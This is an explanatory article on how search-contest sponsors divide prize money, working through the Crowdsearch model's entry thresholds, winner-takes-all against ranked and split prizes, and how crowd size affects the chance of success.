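# Prize rules for search contests: when winner-takes-all draws the most searchers

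## What search contests are and how their prizes can be divided

On December 5, 2009, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) moored ten red weather balloons in parks across the country and offered $40,000 to the first person or team to report the locations of all ten. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found them all in 8 hours and 52 minutes, according to DARPA (2011). The runners-up had found nine balloons and received nothing.

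The balloon hunt was a search contest, which is an open call that pays only those who find a specified target. The sponsor, who offers the prize and wants the target found, describes the target in advance so that everyone can recognise a find. A searcher is anyone who pays the cost of looking, and a finder is a searcher who succeeds. Searchers who fail do not get their costs back.

The target does not have to be a physical object. *Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) applies one model to patent races, open scientific problems and bug bounties, in which software companies pay outsiders who report security flaws. The model also covers Bitcoin mining, where computers search for a number that fits a rule and the first miner to find one earns newly issued coins.

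The sponsor of a search contest chooses a target and a sum of prize money, and must also decide how to divide the money if several people find the target. One finder could take it all, or the finders could share it. This rule affects how much people can expect to earn by searching, and therefore who chooses to search.

### Contests for the best entry, and hired searchers

Many prize competitions reward the best entry, such as the best design, the best essay or the most accurate forecast. Economists often call this kind of competition a tournament, and a competition to be first a race. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) takes the distinction from the economist Curtis Taylor. In a tournament the sponsor fixes the closing date and waits to see how good the entries are, while in a race the sponsor fixes the standard and waits to see when somebody meets it. The paper's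 leading example is the $1 million that the film company Netflix offered in 2006 for a 10% improvement in the accuracy of its recommendations. Under this rule it was possible that nobody would win, whereas a prize for the most accurate program submitted by a certain date would have been sure to have a winner.

In a search contest, as Gersbach and colleagues define the task, every searcher may fail, so the sponsor wants the highest chance that at least one of them finds the target. A second find of the same target adds nothing. The sponsor of a tournament, by contrast, wants the top entry to be as good as possible.

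*Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) uses the same name for a different game, in which players pay for each draw from a range of possible values, decide when to stop, and win if they hold the highest value. For example, two competing firms might each interview candidates for a key post one at a time, hoping to make the better hire. Because this is a contest for the best entry, its lessons about prizes do not necessarily apply to a hunt for a balloon or a software flaw.

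The other alternative is to hire people to look. The sponsor then pays them whether or not they find the target, but decides who searches and where. In a search contest, the searchers make those decisions and bear the cost of failure themselves. DARPA states in its report that contracts, grants or cooperative agreements could not have produced the balloon hunt, and that the prize let it work with thousands of people, most of whom had never dealt with the Defense Department. This is plausible for a one-day search of a continent, but nobody ran a paid search alongside it for comparison. DARPA also had to make this argument, because the law that allowed it to give prizes required it to explain why a prize was preferable to a contract.

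### Four ways to divide $1,000

Take a prize of $1,000 and two people who both find the target.

Under winner-takes-all, one finder receives the whole $1,000 and the other receives nothing. The winner is usually whoever reported first, and the sponsor breaks ties at random. Gersbach and colleagues leave reporting times out of their model and have the sponsor choose the winner at random from the finders. If searchers are equally likely to be quickest, both rules give each finder the same chance of winning.

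Under ranked prizes, the sponsor reserves fixed sums for the first finder, the second finder and so on. With $500 for first place and $500 for second, our two finders get $500 each. If only one person succeeds, that person still gets $500 and the sponsor keeps the other $500. The sums can also differ, such as $750 for first place and $250 for second. A sponsor who invites ten people could even reserve $100 for every possible rank, which amounts to a flat reward of $100 for each person who finds the target.

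Under a split pot, the sponsor divides the $1,000 equally among everyone who finds the target. A lone finder gets all of it, and two finders get $500 each. Halac and colleagues call this equal sharing. A split-pot contest needs a closing date because the sponsor cannot calculate the shares until it knows how many people found the target. A winner-takes-all contest can close at the first valid report.

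The last rule is to pay searchers in proportion to their output, which must be countable. If one person reports three software flaws and another reports one, they divide a $1,000 prize into $750 for the first and $250 for the second. Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010), in *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests*, tested the rule on students adding two-digit numbers. Groups of four divided $20 according to each member's share of the group's correct answers. The same experiment also offered a piece rate of $0.40 per correct answer, regardless of how anyone else did. Under proportional pay, in contrast, the total is fixed, so each answer earns less as the others produce more.

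| Rule | One finder | Two finders | Sponsor's total bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-takes-all | $1,000 | $1,000 to one, nothing to the other | $1,000 in both cases |
| Ranked prizes of $500 and $500 | $500 | $500 each | $500 with one finder, $1,000 with two |
| Split pot | $1,000 | $500 each | $1,000 in both cases |
| Proportional to output (three flaws against one) | $1,000 | $750 and $250 | $1,000 in both cases |

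People use the phrase "shared prize" for several of these rules. In their slides, Halac, Kartik and Liu (2015) use "shared-prize" for contests that pay out the full sum if anyone succeeds and give nothing to those who fail. Their main case is the split pot. Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020) use "sharing the prize" to mean proportional pay in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*. Gersbach and colleagues mean ranked prizes when they ask whether a sponsor should offer one prize or several.

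A $1,000 pot split among the finders and two ranked prizes of $500 each pay the same when two searchers find the target. They pay differently when only one searcher succeeds, which is the usual kind of success in a difficult search. Suppose five searchers each have an independent one-in-ten chance of finding the target. The chance that exactly one succeeds is about 33%, and the chance that two or more do is about 8%. So about four in five successful searches have a lone finder, who would collect $1,000 from the split pot but $500 from the ranked prizes. Whether sharing a prize attracts more searchers than giving it all to a single winner can therefore depend on how the prize is shared.

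When there is one target that each person either finds or does not, proportional pay is the same as the split pot, because every finder has the same output. In the adding-up experiment, anyone who got even one sum right earned something, so it is only loosely comparable to a search in which most people may find nothing.

### What a sponsor may want

"More searchers" is one aim among several, and a rule that serves one of them may do little for another.

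Participation is the expected number of people who choose to search. If a sponsor invites fifty people and each has a one-in-ten chance of searching, participation is five. A sponsor might value participation for its own sake, for instance to build a community of testers who will return for the next contest. More often, the sponsor wants people to search so that someone finds something.

Success probability is the chance that at least one searcher finds the target. To calculate it, work out the chance that everybody fails and subtract that from one. If *k* people search and each finds the target with probability *q*, the success probability is

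1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

For the five searchers with a one-in-ten chance each, this gives 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. With ten such searchers, the chance is about 65%. Doubling the number of searchers does not double the chance of a find, because the added searchers sometimes find what others would have found anyway.

The formula relies on the searchers' chances being independent, so coverage matters. Coverage is the share of the target's possible locations that someone has searched. Ten people who walk through the same park may see little more than one person would, but they would cover much more if each searched a different park. A prize can therefore attract many searchers and still leave most of the area unsearched. After the balloon hunt, DARPA staff interviewed participants about what had affected their teams' performance, and DARPA (2010) lists the geographic coverage and density of a team's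 members among the factors.

The remaining aim is value net of payments, which is the value of a find to the sponsor multiplied by the success probability, minus the sponsor's expected payout. Suppose a find is worth $5,000 and there are the same five searchers. With a single $1,000 prize, the sponsor gains $4,000 about 41% of the time, an average of roughly $1,640. With ranked prizes of $500 and $500, the sponsor often pays only the first $500, so the average rises to about $1,800.

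That comparison assumes that the same five people search whatever the prize rule, which favors the ranked prizes. Some of them might not search if a lone finder would get $500 instead of $1,000, and the probability of success would then fall. A sponsor who cares only about whether the search succeeds may reasonably want a different rule from one who also cares about how much the prizes cost.

None of the four aims takes into account the time and effort that searchers put in. A company looking for flaws in its own product may accept that, but a public agency or a charity might not if its contest leads hundreds of people to spend a weekend on a search that pays only one of them.

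### How a searcher decides

Someone deciding whether to enter a search contest has to weigh the cost of searching against what the search is likely to earn. The cost includes travel, equipment and time, including what the person could have earned elsewhere. Cason and colleagues included these forgone earnings in their 2010 experiment. Most of their students could either enter the contest or take a piece rate, so entering meant giving up a known rate of pay.

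Search costs differ from person to person. A hiker who was already going to cross the valley gives up almost nothing to look for a balloon there, while someone three hours' drive away gives up a day. Costs are also private, meaning that each person knows their own but has only a general idea of how other people's vary. Gersbach and colleagues treat the decision to search as a yes or no, with no choice about how hard to look. They justify this by arguing that starting a search often carries a large fixed cost and that people who have started tend to put in full effort. A yes-or-no choice suits a day's balloon hunt better than a research project that a team can speed up, slow down or abandon.

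The detection probability, *q*, is the chance that a given searcher finds the target. A low *q* means a hard search. In the simplest models, *q* is the same for everyone, so people differ only in their costs.

Under winner-takes-all, a searcher who finds the target may not be paid. Suppose *q* is one half, the prize is $1,000, and one other person is certain to search. You find the target half the time. In half of those cases, the other person fails and you collect the full prize. In the other half, you both find it and you have an even chance of being paid. Your overall chance of winning is 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.25), or 37.5%, so searching brings in $375 on average. It would bring in $500 if the other person didn't search.

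Each person's best choice therefore depends on what others do. Economists call a set of choices an equilibrium if each person's choice is best given the others' choices. Suppose searching costs each of the two people $400. If both search, each spends $400 to earn an average of $375 and would do better not to search. If neither searches, either one could gain $100 on average by searching alone. If exactly one searches, neither has a reason to change, so this is an equilibrium. The definition doesn't determine which of the two searches.

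When search costs are private, people don't know their competitors' costs, so each person has to judge how likely the others are to search. A person's entry threshold is the highest search cost at which they still choose to search. A change in the prize rule that raises these thresholds brings in people who would not otherwise have searched.

All these calculations treat an average payout of $375 as equal in value to a certain $375. That is correct for a risk-neutral person, who values a gamble at its average payout and so values a coin flip for $1,000 at $500. A risk-averse person values the same coin flip at less than $500 and might prefer a certain $400.

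Cason and colleagues measured students' attitudes to risk in their 2010 experiment by offering them a series of choices between a sure $1 and a gamble that paid $3 or nothing, with the chance of winning rising from 5% to 70%. A risk-neutral student should switch to the gamble once the chance passes one in three, while a risk-averse student waits for a higher chance.

Halac and colleagues assume that everyone involved is risk-neutral, and the searchers in *Crowdsearch* also weigh the average prize against their cost. This assumption is easier to accept for a security firm than for a person who takes a week of unpaid leave to join a single hunt, because the firm may enter dozens of bug bounties a year, and its good and bad luck roughly cancel out.

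## Predicting who will search, and why one prize draws the most

A sponsor cannot see each person's search cost but may have a rough idea of how those costs vary. Gersbach and colleagues show how to turn that idea into a forecast of how many people will search, and they use the forecast to compare one prize with several. Their working paper came out in 2023. *Details about Fikri Pitsuwan*, the EconPapers page for one of the three authors, lists no journal version, but the central proof is short enough to check by hand.

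In the model, the sponsor invites *n* people and announces a prize *V*. Each person's search cost is a random draw from the same spread of possible costs. *F*(*c*) is the chance that a person's cost is *c* or less, so if costs are equally likely to fall anywhere from zero to $1,000, *F*($300) is 30%. Everyone knows the prize, the number of people invited, the detection probability *q* and the spread of costs. Each person also knows their own cost but not anyone else's. People decide whether to search without knowing what the others have decided. The sponsor gives the whole prize to one finder, chosen at random.

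### The threshold rule

Your search cost does not affect your chance of winning, which depends on how likely you are to find the target and on how many other people find it. The others cannot see your cost, so they cannot react to it. Each extra dollar of cost therefore reduces your expected gain by exactly one dollar. You search only if your cost is below your entry threshold, the single cost at which your expected gain is zero.

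This reasoning works for any spread of costs. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) has the same rule for a search for several software flaws. It also covers the case in which nobody enters because even a person with the lowest possible cost would expect a loss. The threshold is then the lowest cost in the range.

The rule relies on cost and skill being unrelated. If the people with the lowest search costs were also the least likely to find anything, some of them might stay out while people with higher costs searched.

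### From a threshold to a forecast

The invited people look alike to one another, since nobody knows anyone else's cost, so suppose that they all use the same threshold *T*. Each person then searches with probability *F*(*T*), and the expected number of searchers is *nF*(*T*). A given person both searches and finds the target with probability *qF*(*T*). The success probability is therefore

1 − (1 − *qF*(*T*))^*n*

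Now follow the prize money. The sponsor pays *V* whenever at least one person finds the target, so its average payout is *V* times the success probability. All of that money goes to searchers, and each searcher has the same chance of receiving it. A searcher can therefore expect the average payout divided by the expected number of searchers. Somebody whose cost is exactly *T* must be indifferent between searching and staying out, which means that *T* equals this expected payment:

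*T* = *V* × [1 − (1 − *qF*(*T*))^*n*] / (*nF*(*T*))

In words, the entry threshold is the prize times the success probability, divided by the expected number of searchers.

The threshold appears on both sides because each person's expected winnings depend on how many others search. As *T* rises, the left side rises and the right side falls, since a higher threshold brings in more rivals. At most one value of *T* therefore satisfies the equation, and a sponsor can find it by trial and error in a spreadsheet. A larger prize or a higher detection probability raises the threshold, while inviting more people lowers it.

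A sponsor who doesn't know how costs vary can still put limits on who will search. A searcher without rivals expects *qV*. If all *n* people search, each expects *V* × [1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*] / *n*. Gersbach and colleagues give these limits in general form. For example, with five people, a prize of $1,000 and a one-in-ten chance of finding the target, the limits are $100 and about $82. Anyone whose cost is above $100 will stay out and anyone whose cost is below $82 will search, whatever the others do. If every searcher is certain to find the target, the limits for the same five people are $1,000 and $200. The sponsor then needs to know much more about people's costs, because a searcher's expected winnings depend heavily on how many rivals search.

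This assumes that everyone uses the same threshold, but there can be other equilibria. Gersbach and colleagues give an example with two people who are both certain to find the target if they search. Rescaled to a prize of $1,000, their example has costs ranging from zero to $1,400, with a 40% chance of falling between $600 and $800. Both people can use a threshold of $700, or one can use $800 and the other $600, or they can use any other pair in that range that adds up to $1,400. A person who expects their rival to use a higher threshold does better with a lower one, which in turn makes the rival's higher threshold worthwhile.

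The forecast of total participation still holds in this example, because the expected number of searchers is 1.2 in all of these equilibria. The probability of success, which the paper does not calculate, varies slightly. It is 84% when both thresholds are $700 and 88% when they are $800 and $600. To rule out such cases, Gersbach and colleagues assume that a one-dollar rise in one person's threshold never lowers another's best threshold by exactly one dollar. A sponsor who suspects that many people have nearly the same costs should be somewhat cautious about predictions of who will search.

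### Two people with $1,000 at stake

The smallest useful case has two people, each certain to find the target by searching (*q* = 1). Their costs are equally likely to fall anywhere from zero to $1,000, and the prize is $1,000. Gersbach and colleagues use this case only to compare one prize with a 75–25 split. The thresholds and success probabilities here, and all results for an even split, are additional calculations from their condition.

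Suppose the other person searches whenever their cost is below *T*, which happens with probability *T*/1,000. You collect $1,000 if they stay out and $500 on average if they search, because you then have an even chance of winning the prize. Your expected payment is therefore $1,000 − *T*/2. This equals *T* when *T* is two-thirds of the prize, or about $667. Each person then searches with probability 2/3. Both stay out with probability 1/9, so the success probability is 8/9, or about 89%.

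If the $1,000 is split into two prizes of $500, anyone who searches collects $500, whether or not a rival also searches. The threshold falls to $500, each person searches half the time, and the success probability drops to 3/4.

When both people search, each averages $500 under either arrangement, so the arrangements differ in average pay only when one person searches alone.

The loss of participation is worse when the target is harder to find. If *q* is one half and nothing else changes, the single prize gives a threshold of about $444 and a success probability of about 40%, while the two $500 prizes give $250 and about 23%. A second finder is less likely, so money reserved for one is worth less to a person deciding whether to search. In a very difficult search, two people hardly ever succeed, so the threshold is close to *q* times the first prize, however much the sponsor has set aside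 for the others.

### The proof for any number of ranked prizes

The same thing happens with any number of people and any spread of costs, provided the equilibrium is the common-threshold kind. Suppose the sponsor divides *V* into *n* ranked prizes, *v*₁ for first place, *v*₂ for second and so on, with no later prize larger than an earlier one. It ranks the finders at random. Hold the other people's threshold constant for the moment, and let *r*₁ be the chance that a searcher finds the target and takes first place, *r*₂ the chance of finding it and taking second place, and so on. The searcher's expected payment is

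*v*₁*r*₁ + *v*₂*r*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*r*ₙ

These chances add up to *q*, because everyone who finds the target takes exactly one place. They get smaller down the ranking, because second place exists only if somebody else also finds the target, and third place only if two others do. Tracking the prize money again shows that the chance of finding the target and taking place *m* is the probability that at least *m* people find it, divided by the expected number of searchers.

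Move one dollar from the second prize to the first. The searcher gains a dollar in the event of coming first and loses one in the event of coming second, so the expected payment rises by *r*₁ − *r*₂. A dollar moved up from any lower place helps in the same way, and the expected payment is therefore highest when first place carries the whole sum. Moving dollars down the ranking lowers it. That can go on only until all *n* prizes are equal, since no later prize may exceed an earlier one. Every finder then receives *V*/*n*, and a searcher expects *qV*/*n*. So for any permitted division,

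*Vr*₁ ≥ *v*₁*r*₁ + *v*₂*r*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*r*ₙ ≥ *qV*/*n*

In the equilibrium under any set of ranked prizes, a person at the threshold just breaks even. If a single prize replaced the ranked prizes and nobody changed their behavior, that person would expect to receive at least as much as the search costs, and usually more. People with slightly higher costs would then want to search too. As they joined, the expected payment would fall until someone at a new, higher threshold just broke even. No set of ranked prizes can therefore produce a higher threshold than winner-takes-all. Because a higher threshold means more searchers, winner-takes-all also gives the highest success probability.

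Equal prizes for every rank give the lowest threshold, since a searcher can never expect less than *qV*/*n* under the permitted divisions. Gersbach and colleagues do not consider prizes that are larger for lower ranks. Offering more for second place than for first, for example, could reduce participation further.

### Where the extra searchers come from

Suppose a sponsor invites ten people, each with a one-in-ten chance of finding the target, and costs are again spread evenly from zero to $1,000. By the paper's condition, a single prize of $1,000 gives a threshold of about $96 and a success probability of about 9%. Splitting the money into ten prizes of $100 lowers the threshold to $10 and the success probability to about 1%.

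This comparison is slightly unfair to the ten-prize contest. Both contests advertise $1,000, but the sponsor pays about $92 on average with a single prize and about $1 with ten, because nearly all the money in the ten-prize contest is set aside for people who will never claim it.

The entry condition has a useful consequence here. Multiply both sides by the expected number of searchers, and the result is

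average payout = *T* × *nF*(*T*)

Gersbach and colleagues show that this equation holds for ranked prizes as well as for a single prize. Because its right side rises with *T*, two contests with the same average payout have the same threshold and draw the same number of people, however they divide the money. A single prize draws more people than several prizes with the same advertised total because the sponsor ends up paying out more of that total.

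An earlier proof had already identified unclaimed prizes as the reason a single prize draws the most entrants. Sarne and Lepioshkin (2017), in *Effective Prize Structure for Simple Crowdsourcing Contests with Participation Costs*, studied a contest for the best entry in which everyone has the same known cost and nobody knows how good their own entry will be. They proved that switching from several prizes to one never reduces the chance that a person enters. In their model, prizes go unawarded only when there are more prizes than entrants. In a search contest, prizes also go unawarded when entrants fail, so a sponsor that wants participation has even more reason not to reserve money for lower places.

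Sarne and Lepioshkin note that the programming site TopCoder typically offers a second prize worth half the first, and that the median number of competitors for a task there is two. With so few entrants, one withdrawal can leave the second prize unclaimed. This problem does not arise in the contest Ozdenoren and Erkurt analyze, because every player ends up with some value and can be ranked.

### Splitting the pot draws just as many people

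The theorem covers ranked prizes but not the split pot, which reserves nothing for a second finder who may never appear.

Suppose you and two other people find the target. Under winner-takes-all with random ties, you have a one-in-three chance of $1,000. Under a split pot, you receive $333 for certain. Both are worth $333 to a risk-neutral person. In general, with *k* finders including you and a prize of *V*, winner-takes-all gives you a 1/*k* chance of *V*, and a split pot gives you *V*/*k*.

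The average payments match for every possible number of finders, so a searcher who doesn't yet know that number expects the same payment under both rules, whatever threshold the others use. The entry condition is therefore the same, and so are the threshold, the expected number of searchers and the probability of success. In the two-person case with certain detection, splitting a $1,000 pot gives a threshold of $667 and an 89% chance of success, the same as a single prize. The sponsor also pays the same under both rules, $1,000 whenever anybody succeeds.

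This equivalence follows from Gersbach and colleagues' condition, although the split pot does not appear in their theorem. The theorem gives sponsors a reason not to reserve money for extra finders, but no reason to prefer a single winner to an equal split among everyone who succeeds.

The two rules are equivalent only if ties are broken at random or everyone is equally likely to report first. If people know that one of them is much quicker, the slower ones will prefer the split pot. Neither rule gets people to spread out. *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (2026) points out that equal sharing makes the total payout depend on discovery but not on where people look.

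### When the sponsor is better off with fewer searchers

So far the best rule has been the one that draws the most people. A sponsor who also cares about its bill may want fewer. With *W* for the value of a find, the equation for the average payout turns the sponsor's value net of payments into

*W* × [1 − (1 − *qF*(*T*))^*n*] − *T* × *nF*(*T*)

The prizes matter only through the threshold, so the sponsor can first decide how much participation it wants and then look for prizes that produce it.

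Raising the threshold sometimes brings in another searcher, who helps only by finding a target that everyone else missed. But the sponsor has to raise the expected payment for every searcher, including those who would have come for less. At some point the extra chance of a find is no longer worth the extra money.

In the two-person case, suppose the target is worth $2,000 to the sponsor. One prize of $1,000 succeeds 8/9 of the time and leaves the sponsor $1,000 when it does, so the sponsor nets about $889 on average. Two prizes of $500 succeed only 3/4 of the time, but the sponsor pays $500 when one person searches and $1,000 when both do. The payments average $500, so the sponsor nets $1,500 − $500 = $1,000 on average.

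A single prize of two-thirds of the original sum, or about $667, gives the same $500 threshold as the two $500 prizes. The success probability is again 3/4 and the average payout is again $500, so the sponsor still nets $1,000.

| Prizes | Entry threshold | Success probability | Average payout | Net value, target worth $2,000 | Net value, target worth $4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of $1,000, or a split pot of $1,000 | $667 | 89% | $889 | $889 | $2,667 |
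| $750 and $250 | $600 | 84% | $720 | $960 | $2,640 |
| $500 and $500 | $500 | 75% | $500 | $1,000 | $2,500 |
| One of $667 | $500 | 75% | $500 | $1,000 | $2,500 |

Gersbach and colleagues report only two of these results, the net values of $889 and $960, which they write as 8/9 and 24/25. The other entries come from applying their formulas to the same two people.

If the sponsor must offer exactly $1,000 in total, the best way to divide the money depends on how much the sponsor values the target. Gersbach and colleagues prove that equal prizes are best when this value is low enough, a single prize is best when it is high enough, and intermediate divisions are best for values in between. With two people, an even division is best for a target worth up to $2,000, and a single prize is best from $4,000 upwards. At $3,000, the best division is $750 and $250. These cut-offs are again calculated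 from the paper's formulas, and they would change with more people or a harder search.

A sponsor who can reduce the total doesn't need a second prize. In this model, extra prizes help only by discouraging some people from searching, and a smaller single prize does that directly. A single prize also makes the cost more predictable, because the sponsor pays at most $667. With two $500 prizes, the sponsor must have $1,000 ready in case both people succeed. Dividing the money makes sense when the sponsor can't reduce the total, for example because the terms of a donation fix it or the sponsor has announced it and can't take that back.

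Sarne and Lepioshkin conclude that a single prize is best for both participation and the sponsor's profit. Gersbach and colleagues present their own result as a departure from that, and attribute the difference to search costs being private in their model. The two papers are closer than this suggests, because in both models the result depends on whether the sponsor may offer less than its full budget. Sarne and Lepioshkin's proof replaces a set of prizes with a smaller single prize that draws the same number of people and costs the same on average. If their sponsor had to put the whole original sum into the single prize, it could attract more entrants than it wanted to pay for, and dividing the sum could then leave it better off.

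A public agency might count the searchers' costs and winnings as well as its own. The prize money then cancels out, because it only moves from one party to another, and the total benefit is the value of the finds minus the cost of searching. For a target worth $2,000, a single $1,000 prize leads the two people to spend about $444 on searching, on average, and produces finds worth about $1,778, for a total benefit of about $1,333. Two $500 prizes lead them to spend $250 and produce finds worth $1,500, for a total of $1,250. The sponsor's own ranking is the reverse, because the sponsor treats the winnings of low-cost searchers as a loss and the agency does not. This calculation is not in the paper, but the agency would need something like it before deciding that a cheaper contest was better.

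### Conditions for the theorem

The theorem assumes that searchers' costs differ but nobody knows in advance who has a low cost. It also assumes that each person is equally likely to find the target and to take any given place among the finders. The chances are no longer equal when there is a known favorite, and a weaker person may have little chance of first place but some chance of second. Sarne and Lepioshkin give examples in which a second prize draws in a weaker contestant who would not enter for a single prize. Ghosh and Kleinberg (2014), in *Behavioral Mechanism Design*, found that several equal prizes attract the most entrants when people have the same cost and know the quality of their own entries before deciding whether to enter.

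The entry condition can equate a person's cost with their average payment because it assumes searchers are risk-neutral. If searchers dislike risk, the split pot and winner-takes-all may draw different numbers of people.

Everyone must also know that the target exists, or at least share a fixed belief about whether it does. Gersbach and colleagues sketch an extension in which the number of targets is random and may be zero. If there is at most one target, the prize is in effect multiplied by the chance that the target exists. In the two-person case, a 50% chance makes a $1,000 prize count as $500, and the threshold falls from $667 to $400. It falls by less than half because each searcher also expects fewer rivals. Fixed doubt reduces the chance of winning each place by the same proportion, so a single prize still draws more people than ranked prizes do. The model does not cover people who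 start out hopeful and lose confidence as weeks pass without a find.

Finally, there must be one target that one person can find. Several targets cause little trouble if each has its own prize and one person can find it alone, as with separate flaws in a piece of software. A searcher then adds up the expected payments, and Gersbach and colleagues show that the threshold follows from the sum. By contrast, the DARPA balloon hunt paid only for the locations of all ten balloons, so *q* was practically zero for a person working alone. The entry condition would have predicted that nobody with any real cost would search.

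## Choosing the amount of the prize and the number of people invited

A sponsor who keeps to a single prize still has to decide how much to offer and how many people to invite. A larger prize always attracts more searchers and raises the chance of a find, but inviting more people can reduce both.

The entry threshold rises by a smaller proportion than the prize because everyone knows the extra money will also attract rivals. In the earlier example of two people, where detection is certain and costs are spread evenly from zero to $1,000, a prize of $500 gives a threshold of $400 and a 64% chance of success. A prize of $1,000 raises these to $667 and 89%, and one of $1,500 raises them to $857 and 98%. The second $500 adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and the third adds only 9.

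### Inviting more people

Sending another invitation may cost nothing, but it lowers the threshold of everyone already invited. The new person might still find a target that the others would have missed. Gersbach and colleagues show that the probability of success can therefore rise or fall.

The paper's main example has a $1,000 prize, certain detection, and costs that range from zero to $1,000 but are mostly near the top. With costs in thousands of dollars, the share of people whose cost is at most *c* is *F*(*c*) = *c*^20, so about 12% have a cost below $900 and half have a cost above $966. In the table, the thresholds and success probabilities for two or more people come from the paper, and the other entries follow from its formulas.

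| People invited | Entry threshold | Expected searchers | Success probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | 1.000 | 100% |
| 2 | $915 | 0.339 | 31.1% |
| 3 | $895 | 0.327 | 29.2% |
| 4 | $883 | 0.330 | 29.2% |
| 5 | $874 | 0.337 | 29.5% |
| 6 | $867 | 0.345 | 29.9% |

Inviting three people instead of two lowers the threshold by only $20, but so many people have costs in that range that the chance of any one invited person searching drops from 17% to 11%. The third person does not make up for this drop, so the chance of success falls. It is lowest with four people, slightly below its level with three, and does not return to its level with two until the sponsor invites nine.

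The first row matters more to a sponsor than the small dip below it. A person invited alone always searches, because they have no rivals for the $1,000 and the search never costs more than that. In this case, the sponsor should invite only one person.

The example also depends on everyone using the same threshold. With two people, there is another equilibrium in which one searches at almost any cost and the other almost never searches, because they do so only when the cost is below about $500. Success is then practically certain. Two acquaintances might settle into that arrangement, but strangers answering an open call have no obvious way to decide who should search.

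A second example in the paper avoids this problem. Search costs are spread evenly from zero to $1,000, detection is again certain, and the prize is $1,999. With two people invited, nearly everyone searches and success is almost guaranteed. With four, the cost threshold for searching falls to $704 and the probability of success falls to 99.2%, but that probability rises again as more people are invited. The drop is so small that a sponsor would hardly notice it.

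### Why hard targets are different

A rival reduces a searcher's winnings only if both find the target. When the target is hard to find, that rarely happens, so inviting one more person barely lowers the others' expected winnings and adds another chance that someone finds it.

Gersbach and colleagues turn this into a test. Let *x* be the chance that an invited person both searches and finds the target, which is *qF*(*T*). Let *s* be the percentage by which the share of people willing to search grows when the threshold rises by 1%. One more invitation raises the success probability when

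−(1 − *x*) ln(1 − *x*) / *x* ≥ *s* / (1 + *s*)

The left side is close to 1 when *x* is small and falls towards zero as *x* approaches 1. The right side is always below 1. Since *x* cannot exceed the detection probability *q*, a low enough *q* guarantees that the test is met, whatever the prize.

How low *q* needs to be depends on how tightly costs are bunched. For costs spread evenly from zero, *s* is 1, and extra invitations always help if *q* is below about 72%. For the bunched costs in the table, *s* is 20 and the cut-off is about 9%. Suppose we keep those bunched costs but reduce *q* to 5%, and raise the prize to $20,000 so that a lone searcher still expects $1,000. The chance of success is then 6.9% with two people invited and 9.3% with four.

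Most sponsors turn to a crowd because the target is hard to find, so they can usually ignore this problem. It deserves attention when the task is easy, the prize is large and the likely searchers have similar costs. Software companies also limit who may submit reports, but largely to avoid checking bad ones.

### Very large crowds

Even inviting an unlimited number of people may not guarantee that someone succeeds in the search. As the crowd grows, competition pushes the threshold down towards the lowest cost that anyone has. If that cost is above zero, only a limited number of people can expect to cover it.

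Suppose the prize is $1,000, *q* is one half, and costs are spread evenly from $250 to $1,250. The sponsor never pays out more than $1,000, and nobody searches without expecting at least $250, so there can be no more than four searchers on average. The actual limit is lower because sometimes everybody fails and the sponsor pays nothing. Write *κ* for the expected number of searchers in a very large crowd and *c* for the lowest cost. The chance that nobody finds the target tends to *e*^(−*qκ*), and the entry condition becomes

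*c* = *V* × (1 − *e*^(−*qκ*)) / *κ*

In this case *κ* is about 3.2, and the probability of success approaches about 80% as more people are invited. Gersbach and colleagues calculate that it is 48% with ten people invited, 74% with a hundred and 79% with a thousand.

The spread of costs above the minimum drops out of the formula. A sponsor making an open call therefore needs to estimate only the lowest cost, as *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* also notes. The limiting success probability in fact depends on a single ratio, a lone searcher's expected winnings (*qV*) divided by the lowest cost. These values follow from the formula:

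| Lone searcher's expected winnings, as a multiple of the lowest cost | Success probability in a very large crowd |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0% |
| 1.25 | 37% |
| 1.5 | 58% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 94% |
| 4 | 98% |

The ratio in the example is 2. Doubling the prize to $2,000 would raise the limit from 80% to 98%. No number of extra invitations could raise the limit at the old prize.

Once many people are invited, inviting more usually raises the probability of success towards its limit. Gersbach and colleagues prove this under a condition on how costs are distributed near the minimum, and conjecture that it holds much more widely. The probability can instead fall when everyone's costs are nearly the same. With certain detection, a $2,000 prize and costs between $1,000 and $1,200, the common-threshold equilibrium gives a success probability of 97% with two people and 82% with ten, and the probability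 keeps falling towards 80% as more are invited. Costs this close also allow equilibria with unequal thresholds, so the prediction is less certain.

The result is different if some people can search at no cost. If costs are spread evenly from zero to $1,000, with the same $1,000 prize and *q* of one half, the probability of success is 78% with ten people invited and 99.4% with a hundred. The expected number of searchers rises from about three to about ten. As more people are invited, it keeps growing and the probability of success approaches 100%.

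The same is true when some people enjoy the search, which the model treats as a negative cost. If one person in a hundred would search for fun and *q* is one half, a thousand invitations produce about ten such searchers and a success probability of at least 99%, even without a prize. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* treats a positive minimum cost as more realistic for software, because even a very able researcher has to find the flaw and explain it to the company. A balloon hunt probably has more people who would search for fun.

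### The best amount to offer

A sponsor who counts the cost of the prize should stop raising it before success reaches its maximum. At the best threshold, the value of one more searcher, on the left below, equals that searcher's expected payment plus the raises for everyone who was already going to search:

*Wq*(1 − *qF*(*T*))^(*n*−1) = *T* + *F*(*T*)/*f*(*T*)

Here *W* is the value of a find, and *f*(*T*) measures how many people have costs right at the threshold. The condition identifies a single best threshold when *F*/*f* never falls as costs rise, which is the case when costs are evenly spread. For our two people with certain detection and a target worth $2,000, the best threshold is $500, so the best prize is $667. If the target is worth $4,000, the best prize is $1,000.

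Inviting a third person to search for the $2,000 target lowers the best prize from $667 to about $573. Gersbach and colleagues warn that, in general, inviting more people can either raise or lower the best prize, and so can a more difficult search.

In a very large crowd the answer is simpler. All the searchers have costs close to the minimum, so the sponsor no longer overpays the cheaper ones. It should attract searchers until the value of one more, *Wqe*^(−*qκ*), equals the lowest cost *c*. The best success probability is therefore 1 − *c*/(*Wq*), and the prize that produces it is

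*V* = *Wc* × [ln(*Wq*) − ln(*c*)] / (*Wq* − *c*)

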